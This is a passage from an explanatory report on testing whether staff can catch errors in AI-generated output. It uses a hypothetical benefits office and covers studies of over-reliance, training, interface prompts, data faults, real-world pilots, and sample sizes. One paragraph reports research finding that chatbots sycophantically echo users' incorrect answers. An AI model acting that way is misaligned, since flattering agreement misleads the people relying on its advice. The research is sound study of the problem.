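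Users can also misunderstand the job rather than the tool. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with the help of AI labels. Professional knowledge helped when the label was wrong, but tutors still gave a wrong answer in 66.0% of these cases, compared with 75.5% for the online participants. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting helpful AI suggestions and rejecting misleading ones (*r* = 0.37). This fits the earlier finding that skilled programmers were better at overseeing a coding agent.

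The office can tell the two kinds of gap apart by giving the caseworker the same documents without the AI summary. If he still gets the claimant's income wrong, he needs a refresher on the benefit rules rather than a course on AI.

### What the GSA pilot found

A US government pilot shows how uneven staff knowledge can be. In October 2024, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and purchasing for federal agencies, gave about 250 employees access to Google's Gemini for 90 days in a secure test environment. Halfway through, evaluators interviewed 10 of the 13 most frequent users, according to GSA's *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence users needs* (2025).

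Even these frequent users varied significantly in their experience, expectations and knowledge of AI tools. Most expected to go back and forth with Gemini before they got what they wanted, but some were much more patient than others. They found Gemini most useful for small, concrete tasks. For example, asking it to summarize specific parts of a document worked better than asking it to summarize the whole.

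The interviewees knew that Gemini could give them inaccurate or incomplete information, and they stressed that a person should review its output. But they had no shared method of checking it, and how they checked depended on their experience and on what they were using Gemini for. They asked for more examples and more chances to learn from colleagues, and a few suggested clear rules and examples specific to the agency.

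GSA's evaluators recommended tailoring training to people's previous use of AI, their goals and how often they used the tool. They also advised helping users develop rules of thumb for checking accuracy. For risks users may be less aware of, such as data security and bias, they suggested reminders, guardrails or safer default settings.

These interviews are good for finding out what people want from training, but they can't measure error detection. Nobody compared the interviewees' work with known right answers, and someone who describes a careful checking routine may still miss a wrong figure. The most frequent users also aren't typical. Some of the other 240 or so employees may have given up after one bad answer, and others may have used Gemini now and then without ever checking it. This limits what others can conclude from the evaluation, but it isn't a fault in the work, because the evaluators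 set out to learn how people used the tool and what support they needed.

The benefits office could combine the two methods by planting errors to measure how well caseworkers detect them, then interviewing caseworkers with high, moderate and low use of the tool.

### Does a lesson reduce over-reliance?

The simplest form of training is a short text explaining how the AI works and where it fails. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested such a text with 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and being able to use them effectively and responsibly.

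Puppart and Aru randomly assigned the students to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer version. The longer version also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, described its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave advice on using it. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one.

Each student then attempted eight maths puzzles. For each puzzle, they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution and decided whether to use it. Four of the eight solutions were wrong. These looked trustworthy at first but contained errors that a critical reader should have been able to find. Students who rejected a solution chose their own answer from four options.

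| | Short text (17 students) | Longer text (19 students) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% | Not significant |
| Right advice rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% | Significant (*p* = 0.025) |

The students who read the longer text rejected right advice almost twice as often as those who read the short one. Across both kinds of puzzle, they made the right choice about ChatGPT's advice 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the short-text group. In signal detection terms, *d′* was about 0.73 with the short text and 0.37 with the longer one, while the criterion *c* fell from 0.51 to 0.15. The lesson seems to have made students more likely to object without making them better at recognising errors, though an organisation that measured only the detection rate would have seen a small improvement.

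The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. With so few students, the results are compatible with anything from a fall in over-reliance of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had read the lesson in less than 30 seconds, which probably made the remaining readers more conscientious than average. In two earlier experiments they cite, a short text did reduce over-reliance. They call for larger studies but doubt that such a text would have a large effect.

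The researchers offer two explanations for the result. The lesson may not have taught the students much about ChatGPT's limitations, perhaps because they already knew them. Students who read the lesson reported learning more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. Alternatively, the lesson may have added knowledge without changing how the students made decisions. Both groups took about the same time to decide whether to use the advice.

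Their results also point to a third possibility, that many students couldn't solve the puzzles. Across both groups, students rejected wrong advice 69 times but then chose the right answer only 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time. Someone who can't solve a puzzle will struggle to judge a confident solution to it, however much they know about language models. Caseworkers who can read a payslip might benefit more from the same lesson, though nobody has tested this.

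Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 students aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models fail and included practice in small groups, where students predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, evaluated the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

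Two days later, all 116 students worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the students didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information. Students from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the untrained group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question in 59.2% of cases, compared with 27.9% in the untrained group. The two groups accepted complete prompts at similar rates (74.4% and 79.2%), so there was no clear sign that the workshop had made students suspicious of prompts in general. Workshop students were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

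That result is more encouraging than the Estonian one but doesn't contradict it. The students practiced for two hours instead of reading for four minutes, and Clerc and colleagues mainly measured how they handled prompts, not whether they found a planted error in a finished answer. They also assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual students at random, so the classes may have differed from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test.

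Training people to use a chatbot can also improve its advice, but their mistakes can still affect it. Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users even when the users are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) trained people in AI literacy and prompting before they worked on a ranking task with a chatbot. Afterwards, the chatbot was less likely to copy a user's incorrect ranking, but users' errors still appeared in its answers. The researchers conclude that training alone may not be enough and that the system may have to change. The benefits office's tool writes its summaries without input from caseworkers, so this problem would arise only if the office added a chat function.

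Wrong advice also misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial, despite the course they had taken. None of these studies tested the narrow, practical training that the benefits office needs, such as showing caseworkers three summaries in which the office's tool invented a fact.

### Making users think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes users think about a decision before they can continue, so it doesn't depend on them remembering their training. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argued that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form a general habit of following or ignoring the AI. Explaining the AI's decisions doesn't seem to break this habit, and some studies suggest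 that it makes over-reliance worse. In their experiment, forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but Ghosh and colleagues note that the most effective functions were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

Ghosh and colleagues applied forcing functions to AI-written plans. Many AI tools now write a plan before they carry out a longer task, so users have to judge whether the approach is sound and the text is right. All 214 participants in the experiment described earlier saw the same AI-written plans and drafts. One plan contained an inappropriate step, one left out an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

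Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. What happened next depended on their group:

| Group | Participants | Step before the final judgement | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click "Proceed" | In between |
| Assumptions | 45 | Identify what the AI assumed in at least one step of the plan | Lowest |
| What if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed | Highest |
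| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the "what if" prompt | In between |

The only significant difference in over-reliance was between the assumptions group and the "what if" group (*p* = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). None of the prompts led to significantly less over-reliance than the plain "Proceed" button, and no two groups differed significantly in how often they rejected sound outputs. Ghosh and colleagues describe the assumptions prompt as the most effective way to reduce over-reliance. Their results support choosing it over the "what if" prompt, but they don't show that it works better than no prompt.

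The group without a prompt may also have been more careful than ordinary users, because all participants rated each output twice, wrote comments on it, and could earn a bonus for good comments. People who receive a draft at work would do none of this, so a prompt might make more difference to them.

The adjusted analysis mentioned earlier also reverses two of the unadjusted results, which suggests that it may have counted wrong answers as right ones and vice versa. It puts accuracy at 33% in the assumptions group, 52% without a prompt and 58% in the "what if" group, roughly the reverse of the unadjusted order. It also shows participants doing better on the tasks with planted errors, although they did worse on these in the unadjusted results. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless treat the two analyses as consistent.

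Their interviews with 12 other people give a better idea of how such a prompt could help. Participants often went back to the source material to answer the questions, even when they had paid little attention to it before. One had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. After reading the prompt's question about assumptions, this participant returned to a step in the plan and realised the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have.

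The benefits office should therefore ask caseworkers a question they can answer only by going back to the file. For example, it could disable the "Accept" button until the caseworker enters the number of employers in the payslips. This would take a few seconds and might have exposed the missing second job. Ticking a box labelled "I have checked this summary" would also take a few seconds, but a caseworker could do it without opening the file. After several hundred cases, caseworkers may answer even a good question out of habit.

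Incentives and time matter too. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant. Half of them earned a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. In a separate experiment with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle generally reduced accuracy, but people still relied heavily on the assistant.

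These participants rejected wrong advice twice as often without being taught anything new, so many of them must have been able to check more carefully than they did. But few workplaces can provide the same feedback. The benefits office might not discover a wrong payment for months, if at all.

### Retesting after a change

Suppose the office relabels its scans, lets caseworkers correct figures without approval and runs a one-hour course on the tool's typical errors. If it then repeats the pilot with the same 20 files, the detection rate will almost certainly rise. The caseworkers saw their missed errors in the debriefing and will remember some of them. The office needs a different test to find out whether they have learned to oversee the tool.

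The retest should use new files and new errors. If the course used a missing second job as an example, some omissions in the retest should be of another kind, such as a child who has moved out or a savings account. The office reports results for familiar and unfamiliar errors separately. A large gain on familiar errors alone would mean that caseworkers had learned a list of errors, which can still be useful if those are the errors the tool makes most often. Someone other than the course's teacher should write the new errors, because a teacher who knew them might unintentionally prepare people for the test.

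The number of wrong summaries should also change in the second round. After the debriefing, every caseworker knows that 4 of their 20 summaries were wrong. If the second round also had four, they could stop checking once they had found four and accept the rest. The office therefore gives some caseworkers two wrong summaries and others six, with an average of four.

An untrained comparison group is necessary because people improve with practice and because the new files may be easier. The office draws lots to decide which ten caseworkers take the course now and which ten take it after the last round. All 20 use the improved screen and have been through the debriefing, so any difference between the groups comes from the course or from chance. The results might look like this:

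| | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, first round | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Detection rate, second round | 30 of 40 (75%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| False rejection rate, first round | 8 of 160 (5%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| False rejection rate, second round | 20 of 160 (12.5%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |

The trained caseworkers gained 15 percentage points and the untrained ones gained 10, so the course accounts for at most 5, and with groups this small even that difference could be due to chance. Without the untrained group, the office would credit the course with all 15. The trained group also rejected more correct summaries. Its *d′* was about 1.8 in the second round, compared with about 2.2 in the untrained group. Like the Estonian lesson, the course would have made people more suspicious but no better at telling correct output from incorrect output.

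The comparison has to include everyone the office assigned to a group. Caseworkers who skip the course or skim the handout still count as part of the trained group, because some staff will do the same when the office offers the course to everyone. Without them, the comparison would show only how well the course works for people who pay attention. The office should also ask the trained caseworkers not to discuss the course with their colleagues until the last round ends. If caseworkers share a workspace and are likely to talk anyway, the office can assign whole teams to each group, but it would then need more teams to make the groups comparable.

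To test the new screen, the office would need another comparison in which some caseworkers kept the old screen. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether the 10-point gain in the untrained group came from the relabelled scans, the debriefing, practice or easier files.

The last round takes place two or three months later, again with new files. Clerc and colleagues tested their students after two days and say that longer studies of what people retain are needed. Performance can fade quickly. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged false claims more accurately while they could talk to an AI chatbot, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks. That study tested chatbot conversations rather than a course, so it doesn't show how fast caseworkers would forget their training. If the trained group's advantage has gone by the last round, the office can repeat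 the course regularly or show its main points on screen with every summary.

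## How do pilots expose inconsistent data and poor fit with the work?

Training can't help a caseworker spot an error if the file itself is wrong. Suppose a claimant's savings ran out in March but the record still shows them in May. The tool summarises the record correctly, the caseworker sees that the summary matches the file, and the claimant is refused money they are entitled to. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) warns of a similar case. If someone once had too many assets to qualify for benefits but no longer does, an algorithm can judge them fairly only if the municipality has recorded the change.

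### What stored test data leave out

Late entries are one of several faults that a benefits office's records might contain:

| Fault | Example | Possible effect on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | The claim form has no entry for a partner | The claimant appears to live alone |
| Contradictory records | The form and the bank statement give different incomes | One figure appears without the other |
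| Local code | One branch writes "T2" for a temporary second job | The job is missing |
| Late entry | A new tenancy agreement arrives after the summary | The old rent appears |
| Poor scan | A faint 4 looks like a 9 | The rent is wrong |
| Different recording habits | One caseworker enters an adult son as a household member, another as a lodger | Two identical households look different |

An organisation can easily miss these faults when it tests the model on stored data. The team that prepares the data often drops records it can't read or label. Closed files are also more complete than open ones, because the late documents have already arrived. If all the files come from one branch, they contain only that branch's codes.

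The benefits office's simulation pilot had the same weakness. Its two experts replaced every file they couldn't agree on, which gave the office a reliable answer key but removed the contradictory files. To find out how those files affect the tool and its users, the office has to use files as they arrive.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An early field study of medical AI showed how much input quality matters. Nurses in Thailand photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to answer. Google had built a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

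Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model. They found that it required better images than the clinics could consistently produce. The model rejected poor images to maintain accuracy. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and more than a fifth of their images were rejected.

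Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. This frustrated nurses who saw no sign of disease in the image, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet connections caused further delays. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

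An accuracy figure based only on usable images leaves out patients whose images the model rejects. If a model correctly classifies 90% of the images it accepts but rejects 20 in every 100, only 72 in 100 patients leave with a correct result, assuming one image each.

The team changed the procedure during the study so that a rejected image no longer led automatically to a referral. Instead, eye specialists began to review the rejected images together with the patients' records, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the model itself was 94.7% accurate for vision-threatening disease in a larger study of 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme between 2018 and 2020. Specialists checked every image in that study as a safeguard.

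Image quality may depend as much on who takes the photograph as on the equipment. In a later American study, 42.5% of images from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% of those from specialist clinics, according to MDedge. The specialist clinics had a photographer trained to take eye images, while in primary care medical assistants took them.

### When the user creates the input

An ultrasound operator produces the image the AI analyses, so two operators can get different answers about the same patient. *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Samsung's S-Detect, which assesses lumps in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. Earlier studies had found that S-Detect made junior doctors more accurate, but very experienced operators had usually done the scans and selected the best images for analysis.

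Edström and colleagues had 20 operators scan the same five patients, one of whom had cancer. The operators were eight final-year medical students, three first-year specialist trainees and nine senior trainees who used ultrasound every week. They had ten minutes per patient to scan the lump, rate its risk, choose an image for S-Detect and rate the risk again after seeing its answer. The researchers used the ratings and measurements to work out whether each operator was recommending a biopsy.

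| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biopsy recommendation before AI advice | 69.8% |
| Biopsy recommendation after AI advice | 69.2% |
| S-Detect's own diagnosis, average | 71.3% |
| S-Detect's own diagnosis, range across operators | 40% to 100% |

The advice changed 11 of the 90 recommendations that the researchers could analyse, four from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Students made seven of the 11 changes. In its worst result, which its average does not show, S-Detect recognised the cancer in only 15% of scans.

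Edström and colleagues conclude that the operator had a substantial effect on the AI's diagnosis. The range in operators' scores, from 40% to 100%, is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each operator scanned only five patients and a single answer changes a score by 20 percentage points. If all operators had been equally likely to get a correct answer for a given patient, one or two of the 20 would still be expected to score 100%, and about one to score 40%. S-Detect also did no better for senior trainees (72.2%) than for students (74.4%), although experts rated the seniors' scanning much more highly. The trial does show that different scans of the same lump on the same machine can produce opposite answers. For one benign lump, S-Detect was right in 55% of scans.

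The software was also a poor fit for the decision. It labelled each lump "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant", but the doctor has to decide whether the risk justifies a biopsy.

### What a silent trial can find first

A silent trial would have revealed some of these problems before any patient had to make a second journey. Thai nurses were photographing patients before the model arrived, so Google could have run the model on those images, counted the rejections and timed the uploads. The benefits office can likewise use its silent trial to count blank fields, unreadable scans and unfamiliar codes in each branch's files.

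But a silent trial wouldn't have shown that nurses would retake rejected photographs or disagree with the model's judgement. It also can't test input that people produce only when using the tool, such as the image an operator selects for S-Detect or the messages a person writes to a chatbot. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the lab, but less than 35% when people described the scenarios in conversation.

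Users also know things that the records don't contain. A caseworker can explain "T2" in a sentence, while an evaluator might puzzle over it for a day. Caseworkers may also mention that they keep notes of phone calls in a separate notebook. If so, the tool lacks information that they use in every decision, and a more accurate model wouldn't help.

### Sorting the disagreements

Suppose the benefits office now runs a live pilot in which five caseworkers use the summaries for 200 real claims. Whenever a caseworker changes a fact, the software logs the summary's version, the caseworker's version and a copy of the file at that moment. Without the copy, a document that arrives a week later could make a reasonable decision look like a mistake.

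Two experts then judge each disagreement separately. They see both versions without knowing which came from the tool, and can phone the claimant or an employer if the file doesn't settle the matter. They work through these questions in order:

1. Do both experts reach the same answer? If not, the case has no agreed answer.
2. Did the file contain the right information in readable form? If not, the cause is an input fault.
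3. Did the summary report that information correctly? If not, the cause is a model error. If it did, the caseworker made a user error.

Suppose the caseworkers changed one fact in each of 40 claims:

| Cause | Disagreements | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Input fault | 15 | The people who collect, scan and update records |
| Model error | 12 | The developer |
| User error | 7 | The office, through training or a better screen |
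| No agreed answer | 6 | Whoever writes the benefit rules |

If the office had treated every change as a mistake by the tool, it would have put the error rate at 20% of claims and asked the developer for a better model, which could have fixed at most 12 of the 40. Some causes overlap. When two documents contradict each other, the fault is in the file, but a better tool would have pointed out the contradiction. The experts should note such cases because the developer can still help with them.

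The log leaves out errors that the caseworker and the tool both make, such as using a figure from the same outdated savings record. The colleague who checks the decisions can find these only by comparing some accepted summaries with a source outside the file, such as a recent bank statement.

### When the reference answer is wrong

The experts make mistakes too, and even a few errors can distort the result. In the earlier example of 1,000 summaries in ordinary use, caseworkers reject 30 of the 50 wrong ones (60%) and 5% of the right ones.

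| Answer key | Summaries marked as wrong | Rejected by caseworkers | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Marks 19 right summaries as wrong | 69 | 31 | 45% |
| Overlooks 10 errors that the caseworkers also missed | 40 | 30 | 75% |

Both faulty keys are right about at least 98% of the summaries. The first makes the caseworkers look careless for accepting 18 summaries that were correct. The second makes them look better than they are, which can easily happen if the experts and the caseworkers overlook the same unlabelled scan.

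The problem is worse when errors are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 summaries were wrong, as in the simulation pilot, mislabelling 2% of the correct ones would lower the measured rate only from 60% to 56%. Planted errors help here because the office knows where it put them.

The thyroid trial shows that the choice of reference answer also matters. Edström and colleagues judged S-Detect against laboratory results and the operators against a consensus of three ultrasound experts. The experts recommended a biopsy for four of the five patients, but only one had cancer. If S-Detect correctly called one of the three benign lumps the experts wanted biopsied benign, and the operator then dropped the biopsy, the researchers would mark S-Detect right and the operator wrong. Both verdicts are defensible, because a biopsy can be warranted even if the lump turns out to be benign. But the accuracy of S-Detect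 can't be compared directly with that of its users.

How often experts agree limits what a pilot can establish. Suppose two experts each check the same 100 summaries and each finds 10 wrong, but only 6 are the same. They agree on 92 of the 100, which sounds high. Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because most summaries are right. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

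A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the office used the first expert's verdicts as its answer key, the second expert would have a detection rate of only 60%. The office could not conclude that a caseworker who also scored 60% was worse than the second expert.

Agreement between real experts can be this low. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* cites kappas of 0.58 to 0.64 for retinal specialists who judged whether eye images were good enough to use. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of images that readers called unusable ranged from 3% to 27%. The Thai clinics' images were different, but the model rejected a fifth of them, which is within that range. Experts may therefore not have agreed on the right answer in many of the disputes between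 nurses and the model.

The experts should record their verdicts before they discuss them. Edström's three experts discussed each patient until they agreed, which produced a single answer but no measure of its uncertainty. The benefits office can calculate the detection rate twice, once for the 6 summaries that both experts called wrong and once for all 14 that at least one did. If caseworkers rejected 5 of the 6 and 2 of the other 8, the rates are 83% and 50%. A conclusion that holds at only one of these rates depends on which expert is right.

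### Asylum summaries at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tested two AI tools on real asylum cases in 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other searches for policy information about the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff who used each tool with colleagues who didn't:

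| | Summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results with and without each tool. But technical specialists had read every summary before the decision-makers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore couldn't show whether decision-makers would have caught the faulty summaries, or how missing them would have affected decisions.

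The evaluators looked for over-reliance on the summaries only by interviewing 11 users. None felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but people can be influenced without noticing. The summaries were also harder to check than necessary because the designers, to keep the pilot technically simple, had left out references showing where in the transcript each fact came from. Only 42% of survey respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, and 23% of users were not fully confident in it.

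The Home Office recommended fixing the known limitations before a full roll-out and monitoring the tools afterwards. In November 2025 a minister told Parliament that all asylum decision-makers had access to the policy search and that a full roll-out of the summaries was planned for the new year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025).

*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Open Rights Group, argues that the tool may misinterpret interviews with people whose first language isn't English. The pilot can't settle this because the evaluators had too few cases to test every group, though they found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality. They could have learned more from the rejected summaries by sorting them by cause and by the applicant's language, and by showing some to decision-makers in a simulation.

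### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built an algorithm called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. It used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality and gender. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of incorrect applications.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had interpreted the label "worth investigating" in different ways, and more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

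The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this stage was close to a silent trial. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then changed the weight of groups in the training data, and most of this difference disappeared.

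In 2023 Amsterdam used the revised model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, an employee checked each flag, others investigated and made the final decision, and staff received training and instructions against automation bias.

The pilot still failed on both of the city's aims. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. With 1,600 applications, some of that 22% may be due to chance. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious will tend to flag too many when few are, which would explain the excess flags. Lighthouse Reports suggested that a higher threshold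 could have fixed the excess, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

Accounts differ on whether the pilot compared the model directly with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which helped produce the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could compare the model's results only with earlier figures. If so, a change in who applied could explain part of the difference.

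The project team wanted about one more year to refine the model, but the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. Amsterdam went back to manual screening, although its own analysis had found that caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

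## How many users and cases does a pilot need?

Chance could have affected Amsterdam's results even with nearly 1,600 applications, and the benefits office has only 20 caseworkers and 80 reviews of summaries with a planted error. Whether that is enough depends on what the office wants to learn. A single caseworker can reveal that a problem exists, but estimating how often it happens takes many observations.

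### Discovering that a problem exists

In the office's pilot, one caseworker who never opened an unlabelled scan was enough to show that staff could overlook documents in such scans. How many participants it takes to find a problem like this depends on how common the problem is. If it affects a share *p* of users, the chance that none of *n* users encounters it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

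1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of users affected | 5 users | 15 users | 20 users | 59 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 88% | over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 64% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 18% | 45% |

The best-known rule in usability testing, that five users are enough, comes from this formula. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, reported that one user revealed 31% of a design's problems on average across many projects, so five users would reveal about 85%. His main argument was that a team that can afford 15 users should run three tests of five and fix the design in between, because the later tests also show whether the fixes worked.

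The five-user rule holds on average, but a single test with five users can miss many of the problems. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst group of 20 found 95%.

The formula can also make a test look more thorough than it was. As Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues (2020) explain in *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices*, a team that estimates *p* from its own test can count only the problems it found. With five users, every problem found affected at least one user in five, so the estimate can't fall below 20%, however rare the undiscovered problems are. Using one average for all problems adds to the error. Suppose half of a tool's problems each affect 50% of users and the other half each affect 10%. Using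 the average of 30%, the formula predicts that five users will find 83% of the problems, but they will find only about 69%.

Small samples are still common. *Exploring Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System for Cancer Care* used six participants and justified this partly by the five-user convention. *Key methodological considerations for usability testing of electronic patient-reported outcome (ePRO) systems* recommends five participants per round of testing, but cites a study suggesting that up to 15 may be needed to find serious problems.

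The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises medical device manufacturers to test the final design with at least 15 people, or at least 15 from each group if the device has distinct groups of users, such as nurses and patients. This number comes from Faulkner's data, in which every set of 15 users found at least 90% of the problems. The FDA regards it as a practical minimum and considers a statistically "correct" number extremely difficult to calculate, since users differ in their chance of running into a problem. Nielsen recommends only three or four people from each distinct group because different groups encounter many of the same problems.

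That advice dates from 2016. The FDA issued a revised edition of the guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, in August 2026. A summary of the agency's list of changes by the consultancy Research Collective covers definitions and documentation but not sample sizes, so the minimum of 15 presumably still stands.

Adding users won't reveal a problem that they can't encounter in the test. If none of the office's files had contained an unlabelled scan, 59 caseworkers would have missed that problem, just as five would have. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to consider testing rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm.

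Five or even 15 users are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If one user in five gets stuck, the observed rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 62%. (If the team repeated the test many times and calculated the interval the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.) If three users in 15 get stuck, the observed rate is also 20%, and the interval is about 7% to 45%. The purpose of the FDA's test is to find the cause of a mistake so that the manufacturer can change the design. The FDA says the test is not meant to measure how often a mistake occurs.

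### Estimating the detection rate

The benefits office does want a rate. Its caseworkers caught 48 of 80 planted errors, or 60%. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent observations, the usual approximation to the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

With *n* = 80, this gives 60% ± 11 points, or about 49% to 71%.

But the 80 observations are not independent, because each caseworker reviewed four wrong summaries. Someone who reads payslips carefully will probably catch several errors, and someone in a hurry will probably miss several. Statisticians call this clustering and describe its strength with a correlation, *ρ*. At 0, whether a caseworker caught one error reveals nothing about whether they caught the others. At 1, each caseworker catches either all four or none. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance, a measure of how much the estimate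 would differ from one pilot to the next. The margin of error grows by the square root of this factor:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of wrong summaries per person. With *m* = 4 and *ρ* = 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so the 80 observations contain about as much information as 80 ÷ 1.6 = 50 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 46% to 74%. If *ρ* were 1, the office would effectively have 20 observations, one per caseworker, and an interval of about 39% to 81%.

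The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and 20 caseworkers are too few to measure it precisely. But the office can check whether its caseworkers differ by more than chance. If everyone had the same 60% chance of catching each error, typically two or three of the 20 would catch all four errors and at most one would catch none. If six caught all four and three caught none, the office should suspect real differences between people and use a wider interval.

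The errors form clusters too, since four caseworkers saw each one. As in the coding-agent experiment, a different choice of errors could change the result considerably. If reviews of the same error also have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect rises to 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 and the interval widens to about 44% to 76%. The office needs this wider interval to draw conclusions about similar errors and not just the 20 it planted.

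The larger sample makes the false rejection rate look more precise than it is. Caseworkers rejected 16 of 320 correct summaries, or 5%. Each person reviewed 16 correct summaries, so with the same within-person correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4 and the effective sample is 80. This gives an interval of about 2% to 12%, compared with about 3% to 8% if all 320 reviews were independent.

### Why plant errors at all?

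If the tool is wrong in only 2% of summaries, 400 unaltered summaries will contain about 8 errors. If the caseworkers catch 5 of them, their detection rate is 63%, close to the rate in the pilot with planted errors. But the interval is about 31% to 86%, even without allowing for clustering, so the caseworkers might miss two-thirds of errors or catch 85% of them. The number of errors could also vary by chance, and the office might get 4 or 12 instead of 8.

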